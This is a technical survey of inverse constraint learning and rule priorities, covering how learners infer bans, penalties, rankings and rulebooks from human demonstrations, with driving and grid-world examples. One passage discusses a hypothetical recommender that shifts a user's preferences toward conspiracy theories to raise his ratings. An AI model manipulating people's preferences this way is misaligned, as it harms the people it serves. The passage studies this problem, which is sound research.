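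This learner's confidence in the ban never rises above about 96%, however long drivers stay away. It also loses confidence in rules that nobody has had a reason to break lately. If the next 100 trips are all on the other side of town, its confidence in the ban falls from 96% to 56%, although nothing has happened at the school. The same would happen with a rule that matters only in rare situations.

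*Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (2020) has a robot narrow down the possible constraints as it moves, but the constraints themselves don't change. Research on how software agents learn social norms comes closer to handling rules that change. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) lists several ways to update norms incrementally or adjust confidence in them over time. *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (2020) infers prohibitions from what agents always avoid and tolerates occasional violations, though it assumes that the agents' library of plans never changes.

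In reward learning, researchers have tried models of drifting priorities on real behaviour. According to *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023), Ashwood and colleagues proposed in 2022 that an animal's goals shift with fatigue, satiation and curiosity. Their method represents the reward as a weighted mixture of a few maps of the environment, and the weights change smoothly over time. It predicted animals' behaviour better than earlier methods. In the 2023 paper's model, the reward can switch abruptly instead.

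### Comparing with a dated baseline

Scobee and Sastry themselves handle change by fitting the nominal reward to behaviour from a time when the system was well understood, which they call a baseline, and using only later behaviour as demonstrations. The inferred constraints are then those added since the baseline. Old trips down the street, which would block the ban if they were used as demonstrations, now support it because the learner gets $p$ = 20% from them.

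The experiment with volunteers walking around an obstacle tests this directly on people, with one constraint added on a known date. The method also wrongly forbade three squares, which a user would have mistaken for further changes.

Anything else that changed after the baseline can look like a rule. If new traffic lights make the side street slow, drivers will abandon it and the learner will infer a ban. The method also can't detect that a rule has been lifted, because it only adds constraints. If the baseline dates from when the school was open, the fitted reward may treat the street as unattractive, and a robot would keep avoiding it after the school closed. A learner could look for lifted rules by swapping the two periods, using recent trips as the baseline and older ones as demonstrations. Any ban it inferred from the older trips would then be one that drivers have since stopped following.

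The better the learner knows what a demonstrator would otherwise have done, the less data it needs. As $p$ approaches 1, a single absence becomes overwhelming evidence. *Inverse Safety Filtering* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses an extreme case. Two robots carry furniture together, but only one knows where an obstacle is. Its planner proposes a command, and a safety filter changes the command as little as possible. The second robot knows both commands, and the difference between them shows the direction of the obstacle. If the second robot also knows the obstacle's size, it can work out the distance from the filter's limit on how quickly the safety margin may shrink.

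In 100 simulated runs, this method found 90% of the obstacles, with an average of 0.1 collisions per run. A rival method, which searched for an obstacle position that would reproduce the filtered command, found 80% and reported an average of 7.4 obstacles that didn't exist. Nguyen and colleagues also ran their method on two four-legged robots joined by a rope. But human drivers don't reveal the command they would have given without the rule. And the second robot only adds obstacles to its list, so it would keep avoiding an obstacle that had been removed.

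Engineers can also adapt constraints without inferring them from demonstrations. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from safety goals that a designer sets in advance and adjusts the constraints as the environment changes. A robot using this method can adapt to changing road conditions, but it won't detect a change in people's priorities.

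### Which changes should the learner follow?

Suppose a lorry driver keeps a 30-metre gap in the morning but only 15 metres in the last hour of a long shift. An algorithm that learns hard constraints would set the minimum gap at 15 metres for the whole shift. Letting the minimum vary with the hour of the shift would fit the data better, but a robot would then learn to follow closely at the end of a shift, even though it doesn't get tired.

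People also behave differently as they learn. A newcomer who stops using a road after finding it slow looks much like a driver obeying a new ban. In *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (2020), assuming stable behaviour made the inferences worse when the demonstrator was still learning. Modelling the demonstrator as a learner usually fixed this, even when the model got the details of that learning wrong. In several settings, demonstrators who were still learning were more informative than those whose behaviour had settled, because they helped to separate rewards that settled behaviour left ambiguous. These results are about rewards rather than constraints, as is *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024), which estimates an agent's reward while the agent is still improving.

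Timing can help distinguish a revised priority from a lapse. The effects of fatigue should disappear after a night's rest, whereas a revised priority should last. If drivers break the old limit only when they are very late, temptation is a more likely explanation than a new rule. But even a lasting change may not be one that the learner should follow.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget all that and order fast food. Her first request sets a constraint that her second breaks. A learner of hard constraints would infer from a single fast-food order that the rule no longer applied, even if Alice had only given in to temptation.

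Carroll and colleagues model such cases by letting the person's reward function change, partly in response to the system. In another of their examples, a recommender can show Bob conspiracy theories. He rates the first at −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later one at +100. A system that maximizes the total of his ratings as he gives them will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. Using only his initial preferences would protect him, unless he was already a believer when the system learned them. In that case the system would keep him a believer, and retraining might not help, because Bob would express the same preference again.

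The same thing could happen to a learned constraint. Suppose automated cars follow at the smallest gap seen in human driving, and every year the closest human drivers follow 5% more closely than the automated cars around them. After ten yearly updates, a minimum gap of 30 metres would shrink to 18, although nobody had decided that 18 metres was safe.

Carroll and colleagues measure influence by comparing how preferences change with the system to how they would have changed if it had done nothing. For the cars, a dated baseline and a region without automated traffic would give a rough version of this comparison. It can show that the cars caused the change, but not whether the change was bad. Carroll and colleagues point out that Bob's story can be retold with the same numbers so that the influence looks welcome, like a good teacher's. The mathematics alone can't settle whose judgement should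 count.

They compare eight possible objectives and find that each either encourages undesirable influence or is too cautious. Under one of their own proposals, a policy is acceptable only if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person might come to have. In Bob's case, only doing nothing meets that condition.

Later work disagrees about what to do. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) discusses systems that infer what people would want if they thought harder about their values, but notes that preferences may also adapt to oppressive or addictive surroundings. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) holds that influence is unavoidable and not bad in itself, and that designers should govern it responsibly instead of trying to guarantee neutrality. Under either approach, someone still has to decide which changes are legitimate.

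A partial answer is for a constraint learner to adopt a new prohibition on fairly weak evidence, but ask someone before dropping an old one. A false ban on the side street adds a few minutes to each trip, while wrongly lifting a real one puts children at risk. A learner that relies on the likelihood alone does the reverse. The more cautious learner would collect false prohibitions over time, so somebody would have to review them. It would also still have to work out whether the first driver to pass the school had dropped the rule or had a good reason to break it that day.

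## Can the learner tell when a rule may be broken?

Many drivers wouldn't break the speed limit to catch a flight, but would to get a badly injured passenger to hospital. They rank the rule above convenience and below an emergency. A hard constraint can't express this, because it forbids speeding whatever the reason. If the recordings include even one driver speeding to the hospital, Scobee and Sastry's method drops the rule altogether.

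A limit on average cost has a different problem, because it doesn't depend on how often breaking the rule is justified. Suppose a driver may speed on 1 trip in 100. If 1 trip in 200 is an emergency, the best policy speeds in every emergency and on an equal number of ordinary trips. If 1 trip in 50 is an emergency, the policy has to obey the speed limit in half of the emergencies.

A penalty doesn't depend on how common emergencies are. Suppose speeding is worth 2 points on the way to lunch, 20 points on the way to a flight and 500 points with an injured passenger. With a penalty of 50 points, the driver speeds only when carrying the injured passenger. Fixed penalties were unreliable in new tasks because a large enough reward outweighs them, but in an emergency the reward should outweigh the penalty.

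### Learning the price of a rule

Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues infer penalties of this kind in *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (2021) and develop the method further in *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (2022). They call the penalties "soft constraints", but their agent maximises the reward minus the penalties, with no budget to stay within.

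The learner knows the nominal reward $r$ and looks for a second reward that would explain the demonstrations. The difference between the two is the penalty, $w\cdot\phi(s,a)$, where $\phi$ is a list of features and $w$ gives the price of each one. On a 9-by-9 grid the list has 92 entries: one for each cell, one for each of eight moves and one for each of three colours, counting "no colour". The learner repeatedly plans under $r-w\cdot\phi$ and updates the prices:

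$$w\ \leftarrow\ w+\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{learner}}[\phi]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrator}}[\phi]\Big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and the expectations are average totals per trip. As in Baert and colleagues' method, the price of speeding rises if the learner's plans include more of it than the drivers' trips do, and falls if they include less.

The method requires knowing what the driver stood to gain by breaking the rule. Suppose drivers speed only in emergencies, which are 1 trip in 100, but the records don't mention passengers, so the learner assigns speeding a value of 2 points on every trip. With $\beta=1$, a penalty of 6.6 points would fit drivers speeding on 1% of trips. A robot with that penalty would speed to catch a flight, which the drivers never did.

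### Tests on grids

In the tests, each straight move costs 4 points, reaching the goal earns 10, and anything the rules discourage costs 50. To compare their method with Scobee and Sastry's, Glazier and colleagues had to turn penalties into yes-or-no constraints. They used

$$\zeta=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(p-\sigma)/\sigma}},$$

where $p$ is the penalty and $\sigma$ measures how much rewards vary across the grid. They interpret $\zeta$ as the probability that something is forbidden, but it isn't a posterior probability like those in the Bayesian methods. A penalty of zero gives 27%, and the formula takes no account of how many demonstrations support the penalty.

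Glazier and colleagues tested their method on Scobee and Sastry's grid, where every move goes as planned, and counted anything with $\zeta$ of at least 0.6 as forbidden. They report that their method did better than Scobee and Sastry's with few demonstrations and about as well with more. Raising the cutoff to 0.7 produced fewer false constraints but made the predicted routes less accurate.

They then used random grids with six blue cells, six green cells and six other penalised cells. In one version, 10% of moves failed and sent the agent in a random direction. With or without these failures, the learner rarely added a penalty that didn't exist, and its routes grew closer to the demonstrators' as it saw more demonstrations.

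These grids hardly test whether the learner can recognise a justified exception. A detour of up to 12 extra straight moves is better than a 50-point penalty, and a 9-by-9 grid rarely requires one that long. The demonstrators therefore had little reason to break a rule on purpose. All the penalties were also the same size, so the learner never had to work out which rules mattered more.

The 2022 paper adds a transfer test. The learner inferred penalties from 50 demonstrations on one grid, then received 50 more on a new grid with a different start, goal and arrangement of penalised cells. Over 50 repetitions, learners that kept their old penalties learned faster, earned more reward and matched the demonstrators better than those that started again. A learner can carry over penalties on colours and moves, but not on particular cells. Both groups of learners received the new demonstrations, so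 the test shows that old penalties give a head start, but it doesn't show that a robot could rely on them alone.

### Shifting attention

The learned penalties already determine when a rule is worth breaking, provided people weigh reward against penalty consistently. But people often don't, and Glazier and colleagues want an agent that can imitate or anticipate human choices. They therefore compute two policies, one that ignores the penalties and one that includes them, and use a psychological model to choose between the two policies' actions at each step.

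The model is multi-alternative decision field theory. It assumes that a person deciding between several options thinks about one criterion at a time. At each moment, an option gains or loses preference according to how it compares with the average of the others on that criterion. Attention then moves at random, and preferences accumulate:

$$P(t+1)=S\,P(t)+C\,M\,W(t+1).$$

$P$ holds the current preference for each option. $M$ holds the score of each option on each criterion, $W$ picks out the criterion that has the person's attention, and $C$ compares each option with the others. $S$ carries earlier preferences forward and makes similar options compete with each other. The process stops after a set time, or when the preference for one option reaches a threshold.

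Here the criteria are the two policies, and an action's score on each is the probability that the policy would choose it. The table applies one of Glazier and colleagues' examples to driving.

| Action | Policy without penalties | Policy with penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Keep to the limit | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Go slightly over | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Go far over | 1/2 | 1/6 |

Averaging the two policies can never make "slightly over" the most likely choice. Its average probability is always 1/3, and the other two actions share the remaining 2/3, so at least one of them must have 1/3 or more. But people tend to favour a compromise between two extremes, and the psychological model can reproduce this. The effect depends on the competition between similar options in $S$. Moving attention back and forth between the criteria isn't enough on its own, because "slightly over" is exactly average on both and so gains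 nothing from the comparison.

Glazier and colleagues also prove that the model can reproduce any probability distribution over the available actions. But the proof gives each action its own criterion and sets the attention to that criterion equal to the action's probability, so the result has little bearing on the two-criterion version they use.

The main test used 100 random grids, with penalties learned from 200 demonstrations on each. It compared the psychological model with a weighted average of the two policies and with a greedy rule, which takes the action with the highest value under either policy. The psychological model reached the goal in fewer steps, with lower penalties and fewer broken rules. Its routes were also closer to the demonstrators' than those of the weighted average, especially when the policy with penalties had most of the weight. Both methods matched the demonstrators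 less well as the weight moved to the policy without penalties.

That last result is unsurprising, because the demonstrators were simulated agents following the best policy for the true penalties, with no shifting attention or taste for compromise to imitate. The psychological model may also have done better simply because it is less random. When all the weight is on one policy, it always takes that policy's best action, while the weighted average still picks actions at random according to their probabilities. Glazier and colleagues planned experiments with people, which would be a better test.

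Even if the model fits people well, a robot shouldn't necessarily copy it. Because of the compromise effect, a choice can depend on irrelevant alternatives. Adding a reckless option to the list could make moderate speeding more likely, even with the same passenger and road. The model might be more useful for predicting such a choice and warning the driver.

### Switching between two policies

An earlier system, described in *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, also used two policies. Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018) tested it on the video game Pac-Man. The player earns 10 points for each dot, 500 for eating all the dots and 200 for eating a "scared" ghost. Ghosts are scared for 40 frames after the player eats a special capsule. The unwritten rule was not to eat ghosts.

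The learner saw 100 games by a simulated player that obeyed the rule but moved at random 3% of the time. It estimated a reward from these games by inverse reinforcement learning and trained a rule-following policy on it. A separate policy maximised the ordinary score. Over 100 games, the rule-following policy averaged 1,269 points and 0.03 ghosts, while the other averaged 1,676 points.

A contextual bandit then chose which policy to use at each step. This is an algorithm that learns by trial and error which of several options works best in each situation. Its reward for using a policy was

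$$\lambda\big(r_C+\gamma V_C\big)+(1-\lambda)\big(r_R+\gamma V_R\big),$$

where $r_C$ is the reward estimated from the demonstrations, $r_R$ is the game's own reward, and $V_C$ and $V_R$ are the expected future rewards of each kind. The user sets $\lambda$ between 0 and 1.

For moderate values of $\lambda$, the bandit learned to play for points while no ghost was scared, since it couldn't break the rule then, and to switch to the rule-following policy as soon as a ghost became scared. An observer can also see which policy is in control at any moment.

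But how often the agent broke the rule depended on the user's choice of $\lambda$. At 0.215 or below, the agent ate many ghosts, and above 0.22 it ate almost none. The rewards explain most of this. On the scale Noothigattu and colleagues used, the learned reward for eating a ghost was about −930, against +200 in the game. If future rewards are ignored, the two cancel when $\lambda$ is about 0.18. Every ghost is worth the same 200 points, so either all of them are worth eating or none are. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) likewise describes Pac-Man as either leaving ghosts alone or scoring more points, depending on $\lambda$. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest that future work could learn $\lambda$ from demonstrations.

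Glazier and colleagues object that this design doesn't extract constraints that an agent could use elsewhere, and doesn't necessarily find the best combination of the two goals. Switching would also be too crude for driving, because a driver who broke the speed limit by switching to a policy that ignores every rule would also ignore red lights and pedestrians. If each rule has its own penalty, an emergency can outweigh the speed limit without outweighing the other rules.

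### Demonstrators with different priorities

Some drivers may speed more readily because they value time more, not because they have an emergency. Shah and colleagues' May 2026 method, multi-objective constraint inference, can represent such differences. It gives each of $K$ types of demonstrator its own weights $w_k$ on the objectives, and all of them the same hard constraints $C$. The trajectories are unlabelled, so the learner estimates how likely it is that each type produced a given trajectory $\xi$:

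$$P(\text{type }k\mid\xi)=\frac{m_k\,L_k(\xi)}{m_1L_1(\xi)+\dots+m_KL_K(\xi)}.$$

Here $m_k$ is the share of demonstrators of type $k$, and $L_k(\xi)$ is the probability that a demonstrator of that type would take trajectory $\xi$, given the type's weights and the shared constraints. If two types are equally common and a trajectory is four times as likely for one of them, the learner assigns it 80% to that type and 20% to the other. It then uses these percentages to update each type's weights, adds constraints that make the whole collection of trajectories more likely, and repeats.

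In the example with agents that liked grass or rocks, the learner recovered both preferences from 20 shuffled trajectories, ten from each type of agent. On a 5-by-5 grid, the learner took 0.7 seconds. McPherson and colleagues' method, which doesn't have to estimate a reward, took 0.3 seconds, and a method that represents the constraint with a neural network took 8.9.

But the evidence for two types was surprisingly weak. In the test with 50 sets of demonstrations, allowing two types instead of one raised the average log-likelihood by only 0.033 per trajectory. Over 20 trajectories, that makes the data about twice as likely. Shah and colleagues also have to choose the number of types in advance.

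They acknowledge that the method can't infer a rule that people occasionally break, and give a speed limit as an example. If one ambulance speeds, the learner can no longer infer a hard constraint against speeding for anyone. With a feature for speeding, it could still infer that ambulance drivers have a weak dislike of speeding and commuters a strong one. This might predict both groups' behavior well, but it would treat ambulance drivers as caring less about the limit, when they may just have better reasons to break it.

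### Recovering the ranking itself

Penalties give rules a kind of priority order, because a rule with a larger penalty matters more. *Learning and Obeying Conflicting Norms in Stochastic Domains* describes a 2018 algorithm by Kasenberg and Scheutz that starts with a set of norms and looks for the weights that best explain how people behave when the norms conflict. But with weights, enough violations of a minor norm can always outweigh a violation of a major one, which a lexicographic ordering doesn't allow.

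Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, learn such an ordering from choices between pairs of options. Their model compares options on the first objective, and moves on to the next only if the difference is too small to matter:

$$P(x\succ_i y)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_i(r_i(x)-r_i(y)-\varepsilon_i)}}.$$

This is the probability that $x$ is significantly better than $y$ on objective $i$. The parameter $\alpha_i$ is how consistent the choices are, and the threshold $\varepsilon_i$ is the smallest difference that counts. The learner estimates the objectives, their order and the thresholds together, so nobody has to specify in advance which objective comes first.

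They applied this to liver transplants in the United States in 2019. The learner treated each transplant as a choice of the recipient over the other patients waiting, which gave about 2.45 million comparisons. "Need" was based on how long a patient would survive without a transplant, and "benefit" was the number of extra days the liver would give them.

Under an ordinary single reward, one day of need counted as much as about 1.6 days of benefit, so a patient who would gain 120 more days could take priority over one whose need was greater by 75 days. The ordered model ranked patients by need first and compared benefit only when their needs differed by less than about 65 days. This fits American practice, in which the sickest patients receive offers first and their doctors may decline a liver in the hope of a more beneficial one.

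Hüyük and colleagues conclude that no amount of benefit can outweigh a gap in need of more than 65 days. But their fitted first objective still gives benefit a small weight, 0.0001 against 0.0139 for need. Taken literally, these weights mean that about 1,500 extra days of benefit would offset a gap of 75 days. (The benefit weight is rounded to one digit, so the figure could be anywhere from 1,000 to 3,000 days.) The result could therefore reflect either a strict priority for need or a tradeoff in which only a very large benefit can outweigh it.

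Thresholds can also make preferences circular. Suppose a driver prefers the safer of two routes, but prefers the faster one when their safety differs by less than 1 point.

| Route | Safety | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway | −0.6 | 2 |
| Main road | 0 | 0 |
| Back road | 0.6 | −2 |

The driver prefers the motorway to the main road and the main road to the back road, because the safety difference in each pair is only 0.6. But the motorway and the back road differ by 1.2, so the driver prefers the back road to the motorway. People may choose like this, but a robot that does so needs another way to decide when all three routes are open.

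### A strict rule or a very high price?

On any finite list of options, a large enough weight gives the same choices as a strict ranking. Hüyük and colleagues point out that this isn't always true when the objectives are continuous, but a learner only sees finitely many choices. It can therefore rule out a strict ranking from behaviour, but it can't confirm one.

Suppose the recordings contain only trips to lunch and to the airport, and nobody speeds. A strict rule fits these trips, and so does any penalty well above 20 points. More trips of the same kind hardly help distinguish the two. With $\beta=1$ and a penalty of 30, a driver who could gain 20 points by speeding would do so about once in 22,000 trips, so a thousand trips without speeding are only 1.05 times as likely under a strict rule as under that penalty.

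The learner can infer much more from one trip with an injured passenger. If the driver speeds, the rule isn't strict and the penalty for breaking it is probably below 500. If the driver keeps to the limit, the penalty is probably above 500, but the learner still can't tell whether the driver would have sped if more had been at stake.

Without such a trip, the learned penalty depends partly on when training stops. In Glazier and colleagues' update, the penalty for speeding rises whenever the learner speeds more often than the demonstrators. If the demonstrators never speed, the penalty keeps rising, but more and more slowly. If speeding is worth 20 points on each trip and the step size is 0.1, the penalty reaches about 24 after 1,000 updates and 27 after 10,000. A robot with either penalty would speed for the injured passenger, and for anything else worth 30 points. A robot with a hard constraint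 would refuse in both cases, and the demonstrations give no evidence for either policy on the trip to the hospital.

The learner needs evidence from situations with higher stakes, but real emergencies are rare and nobody should create them to collect data. Researchers could put drivers in a simulator or ask them what they would do, although people may not act the way they say they would.

### Exceptions that don't depend on the stakes

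Giving each rule a penalty works only if people break rules when the gain is large enough. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, suggest that people also consider other things. They studied the rule against jumping a queue. A customer at a deli who has dropped a spoon can probably go to the front for a new one, and so can someone buying water for an injured cyclist. A customer who wants a glass of tap water usually can too, but one who wants a soda can't, even if both requests would delay the queue equally. The customer who wants a soda may want it more, so the size of the gain alone doesn't explain the difference.

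Awad and colleagues propose that when people judge whether a rule may be broken, they sometimes weigh the outcomes and sometimes ask what would happen if everyone felt free to break it. They recruited 407 people and analysed the answers of the 301 who passed attention checks. Each participant judged scenarios about jumping a queue in a deli, in an airport or for a bathroom. Participants also estimated the delay, the benefit to the person jumping the queue and what would happen if people could always do this.

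The researchers say they are studying what people think is right, rather than what is right. They also warn that a system that learns from examples will make mistakes when a justified exception looks very different from anything in its training data. A penalty learner could include "what if everyone did this?" as a feature, but someone would have to supply the answers, because a recording of one person jumping a queue shows only what happened when one person did it.

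## Do inferred constraints follow human priorities better than hand-written orderings?

A delivery van has stopped to unload in a car's lane on a road with a solid centre line. The car behind can wait, squeeze past inside its lane, or cross the line to leave more room. Suppose most drivers would cross once the road ahead was clear. A designer could try to make an automated car do the same by deciding in advance how to rank safety, saving time and staying behind the line. Or a learner could infer what drivers avoid in this situation from recordings of their driving.

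### Working down a ranking

A strict ranking with safety first would make a car wait if waiting were even slightly safer. Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, object that such a ranking rules out taking a minimal risk for a large saving. They give each objective a tolerance, which is how much of it the planner may give up to improve lower-ranked objectives, and let the ranking depend on the state. In their example, a car can drive itself only on some roads. The planner puts travel time first when the driver is rested, but when the driver is tired it puts using the self-driving roads first, with no tolerance.

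In each state $s$, the planner starts with all the available actions, $A_1(s)$. It then takes the objectives in order and keeps only the actions that are close to the best:

$$A_{i+1}(s)=\Big\{a\in A_i(s):\ \max_{a'\in A_i(s)}Q_i(s,a')-Q_i(s,a)\le\eta_i\Big\}.$$

Here $Q_i(s,a)$ is the value of action $a$ on objective $i$, and $\eta_i$ is the tolerance. The options at the van might look like this, using invented figures.

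| Option | Risk of injuring someone | Delay | Crosses the line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 1 in a million | 5 minutes | no |
| Cross the line | 2 in a million | none | yes |
| Squeeze past | 20 in a million | none | no |

Suppose the designer ranks safety first, then time, then the line. With no tolerance on safety, the car waits, and time and the line never affect the choice. With a tolerance of 5 in a million, waiting and crossing both remain, and the car crosses because that is faster. With a tolerance of 25 in a million, all three options remain. The car then rejects waiting because of time and crossing because of the line, so it squeezes past the person unloading. The same ranking can produce any of the three choices, so the designer has to choose the tolerance as carefully as the order.

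Small losses also add up over a trip. If the planner may give up $\eta$ at every step, the total loss can reach $\eta/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 times $\eta$ when the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99. Wray and colleagues therefore divide the total loss the designer will accept by 100 to get the tolerance for each step.

Skalse and colleagues apply the same idea to an agent that learns by trial and error. The agent keeps a separate value estimate for each objective and works down the ranking. They prove that one version finds the best policy under the ranking if the tolerance is smaller than the gap between the values of any two actions, but in general nobody knows that gap in advance.

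With a lexicographic ordering, unlike a constraint, the designer doesn't have to know how safe the road can be. A risk limit of 1 in a million may be impossible to meet in heavy traffic, whereas a lexicographic agent tries to be as safe as it can. But it can end up ignoring its other objectives. On a large grid with unsafe squares and occasional random moves, one of Skalse and colleagues' agents was the safest of all those tested but earned no reward. Two of their other agents earned more reward than any rival method and were about as safe as most of them.

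In a simulated junction with dense traffic, every method Skalse and colleagues tried crashed about as often as an agent that acted at random. The lexicographic agents still learned to reach their destination more often. The researchers describe this as failing gracefully, but a car that can't work out how to avoid collisions should probably stop rather than continue to its destination.

A strict ranking can also express preferences that no single reward can. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, study preferences without assuming continuity, a standard condition. Suppose someone prefers being on time to being late, and being late to injuring a person. Continuity means that they find being late exactly as good as some gamble between being on time and injuring a person. If they would rather be late than take any such gamble, however small the risk of injury,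 representing their preferences requires at least two ranked rewards. Few drivers have such preferences, since they accept a small risk of injuring someone whenever they drive.

### Rulebooks

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe a more flexible kind of written ordering, which they used for self-driving cars at nuTonomy. Each rule gives every possible outcome a violation score, with zero for full compliance. The score could be the time spent above a speed limit, or the kinetic energy transferred to people's bodies in a collision. If the car can't avoid breaking a rule, it can try to break it as little as possible.

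The designer of a rulebook doesn't have to rank every pair of rules. In an example from *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026), avoiding collisions outranks using turn signals correctly, but the safety of property and the safety of animals may have no ranking between them. Two rules can also have equal rank. A weighted sum corresponds to a rulebook in which all the rules have equal rank, and a lexicographic ordering corresponds to one in which every rule ranks strictly above or below every other.

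An outcome $x$ is at least as good as an outcome $y$ if

$$\text{for every rule } r \text{ with } r(x)>r(y),\ \text{there is a rule } r'>r \text{ with } r'(x)<r'(y).$$

In words, $x$ may break a rule more badly than $y$ only if $y$ breaks a more important rule more badly than $x$.

Censi and colleagues use an example much like the van. Their top rule is not to get stuck behind an obstacle. Two rules come below it, staying in the lane and keeping clear of the obstacle, and neither ranks above the other. Crossing the line and squeezing past are both better than waiting, but the rulebook doesn't determine which is better. Ranking clearance above staying in the lane makes the car cross the line, and the opposite ranking makes it squeeze past.

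Under one proposal, national regulations based on public debate would ideally settle priorities between conflicting rules, and developers would resolve whatever remains. A country could start from an international rulebook and add its own rules. This requires no driving demonstrations, and people can discuss the ranking before any car uses it.

Even a good ranking of rules is not enough if the planner looks only a few seconds ahead. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a car overtaking a long truck as it approaches a no-overtaking sign. The car breaks no rule for the next few seconds, but by the time it reaches the sign it may have no room to move back. A constraint inferred from drivers who think ahead might forbid starting to overtake there, because it tends to rule out states from which a violation is unavoidable.

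### What the written rules leave out

The main argument for inferring constraints is that designers forget things. With 14 rules, a designer has 91 pairs to consider, and the rules themselves may be incomplete. *The Reasonable Crowd* (Helou, Dusi and colleagues, 2021) compared a rulebook by driving experts with people's judgements of simulated drives. The judgements showed that the experts needed to add rules about comfort and about giving way at pedestrian crossings.

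People also treat small and large violations differently. In one pair of drives, the first car came far too close to a vehicle on its right, and the second went slightly onto the wrong side of the road. The experts had ranked staying on the correct side of the road above keeping a safe distance from other vehicles, so the first drive was better under their rulebook, but all 14 people who judged the pair preferred the second.

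But drivers' behaviour isn't always a good guide either. If many of them squeeze past delivery vans at half a metre, a constraint learned from their driving will allow that gap. A hand-written rule can require more room than most drivers leave.

### The closest comparison so far

No experiment seems to have compared an inferred constraint with a hand-written ordering on the same task. Mronga and Kirchner found that their learned weights did better than a strict ranking, but they had learned that ranking from demonstrations too. Helou and colleagues come closest to this comparison, though their models learned from people's preferences instead of demonstrations.

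Sixty-five people watched videos of a simulated car driving through the same situation in two different ways and said which drive was more reasonable. The researchers combined their answers to find the preferred drive in each of 1,682 pairs, which came from 92 situations. The experts had written their rulebook without seeing these data. The learned models were trained to predict the preferred drive from the difference between the two drives' violation scores on each of the 14 rules.

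Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) later tested a different written rulebook on the same data in *ScenicRules*. They collected 19 rules and ranked them in groups, with collisions and other immediate dangers at the top, followed by keeping to the road, then clearance.

| Method | Share of pairs predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Experts' rulebook, with a small learned model for pairs it couldn't rank | 78.4% |
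| Learned weighted sum | 79.1% |
| Random forest, a learned model that is hard to interpret | 82.3% |
| Chang and colleagues' rulebook | 80.9% |
| The same rulebook with tuned thresholds | 81.8% |

The margins of error are about 2 to 3 points, so these differences are small. The median person agreed with the combined answers 84.1% of the time.

Chang and colleagues attribute much of their rulebook's error to disagreement between people, but that can't explain all the errors of the experts' rulebook. On the 763 pairs where more than 90% of people agreed, the experts' rulebook still got about 100 wrong. It was right 86.8% of the time, compared with 90.4% for the weighted sum and 93.3% for the random forest.

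The learned models also had an advantage that is unusual in inverse constraint learning, because experts had already written the rules and worked out how to measure each violation. The models only had to learn how much each rule mattered, so the test gives little evidence about whether a learner could have discovered the rules. It also covers only sunny weather on two simple maps, without traffic lights or bicycles.

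### A new context

Now suppose the car reaches the van in fog. Nobody mentioned fog in the ranking, but the car can't see whether anything is coming, so the estimated risk of crossing rises to 30 in a million. With a tolerance of 5 in a million, the car waits. The ranking leads to a sensible decision because its top objective is about consequences. A written rule that only required 1.5 metres of clearance would still allow the car to cross.

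A learner trained only on clear-weather recordings of the van learns that drivers cross the line in those conditions. The recordings don't show what drivers do in fog, so the learner may cross then too. To learn that drivers wait in fog, it needs enough recordings made in fog and labelled as such.

A designer can foresee a situation and still not know what people want in it. In one of Chang and colleagues' situations, several pedestrians came close to the car. The written ordering favoured changing lanes to give them more room, but most people preferred the car to stay on course, because the pedestrians had caused the problem and a sudden manoeuvre would be harder to predict. A learner might have learned this preference from drivers in the same situation.

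### A changed priority

After an accident, the local council decides that room for people unloading matters more than the centre line. If the rulebook doesn't yet rank these two rules, someone can add the ranking, and it takes effect that day. Censi and colleagues prove that adding a missing ranking preserves every strict preference the rulebook already implied. Merging rules of equal rank or adding a new rule below all the others also preserves those preferences. Reversing an existing priority may not, so someone would have to check which earlier decisions it changes.

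A learner could pick up the council's decision only after drivers began following it and, as with the street by the school, many trips showed that they had stopped squeezing past. It does better when drivers gradually start leaving more room and nobody updates the rulebook, because then only the learner's constraints will change. Written thresholds can also be wrong from the start. Helou and colleagues' data suggested that their experts had required too much distance from pedestrians on the pavement, and hadn't increased the distance from pedestrians in the road enough at higher speeds.

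### A rare emergency

A child runs out from behind the van when the car is too close to stop. The oncoming lane is empty, so the car could avoid the child by crossing the line. An ordering that ranks avoiding collisions above not crossing the line gives the right answer even if nobody has recorded such a case. Chang and colleagues describe a similar real event, in which a scooter rider fell in front of a Waymo car, which swerved into the next lane, almost into oncoming traffic.

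In the recordings, drivers passing vans cross the line slowly, after checking the road. A learned constraint might forbid crossing it at speed because no recorded driver did, and the car would then hit the child. A learner that infers penalties could avoid this if its nominal reward included a large enough loss for hitting a child, but then a designer would have supplied the most important priority by hand.

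Including some emergencies in the training data may not be enough. About 14% of Helou and colleagues' pairs included a collision. In one pair, the car hit either a vehicle or a pedestrian, and 29 of 34 people thought hitting the vehicle was more reasonable. The experts' rulebook gave the same ranking, but the weighted sum and the random forest both ranked hitting the pedestrian as better. Both models had good overall accuracy, and this serious mistake barely affected their scores.

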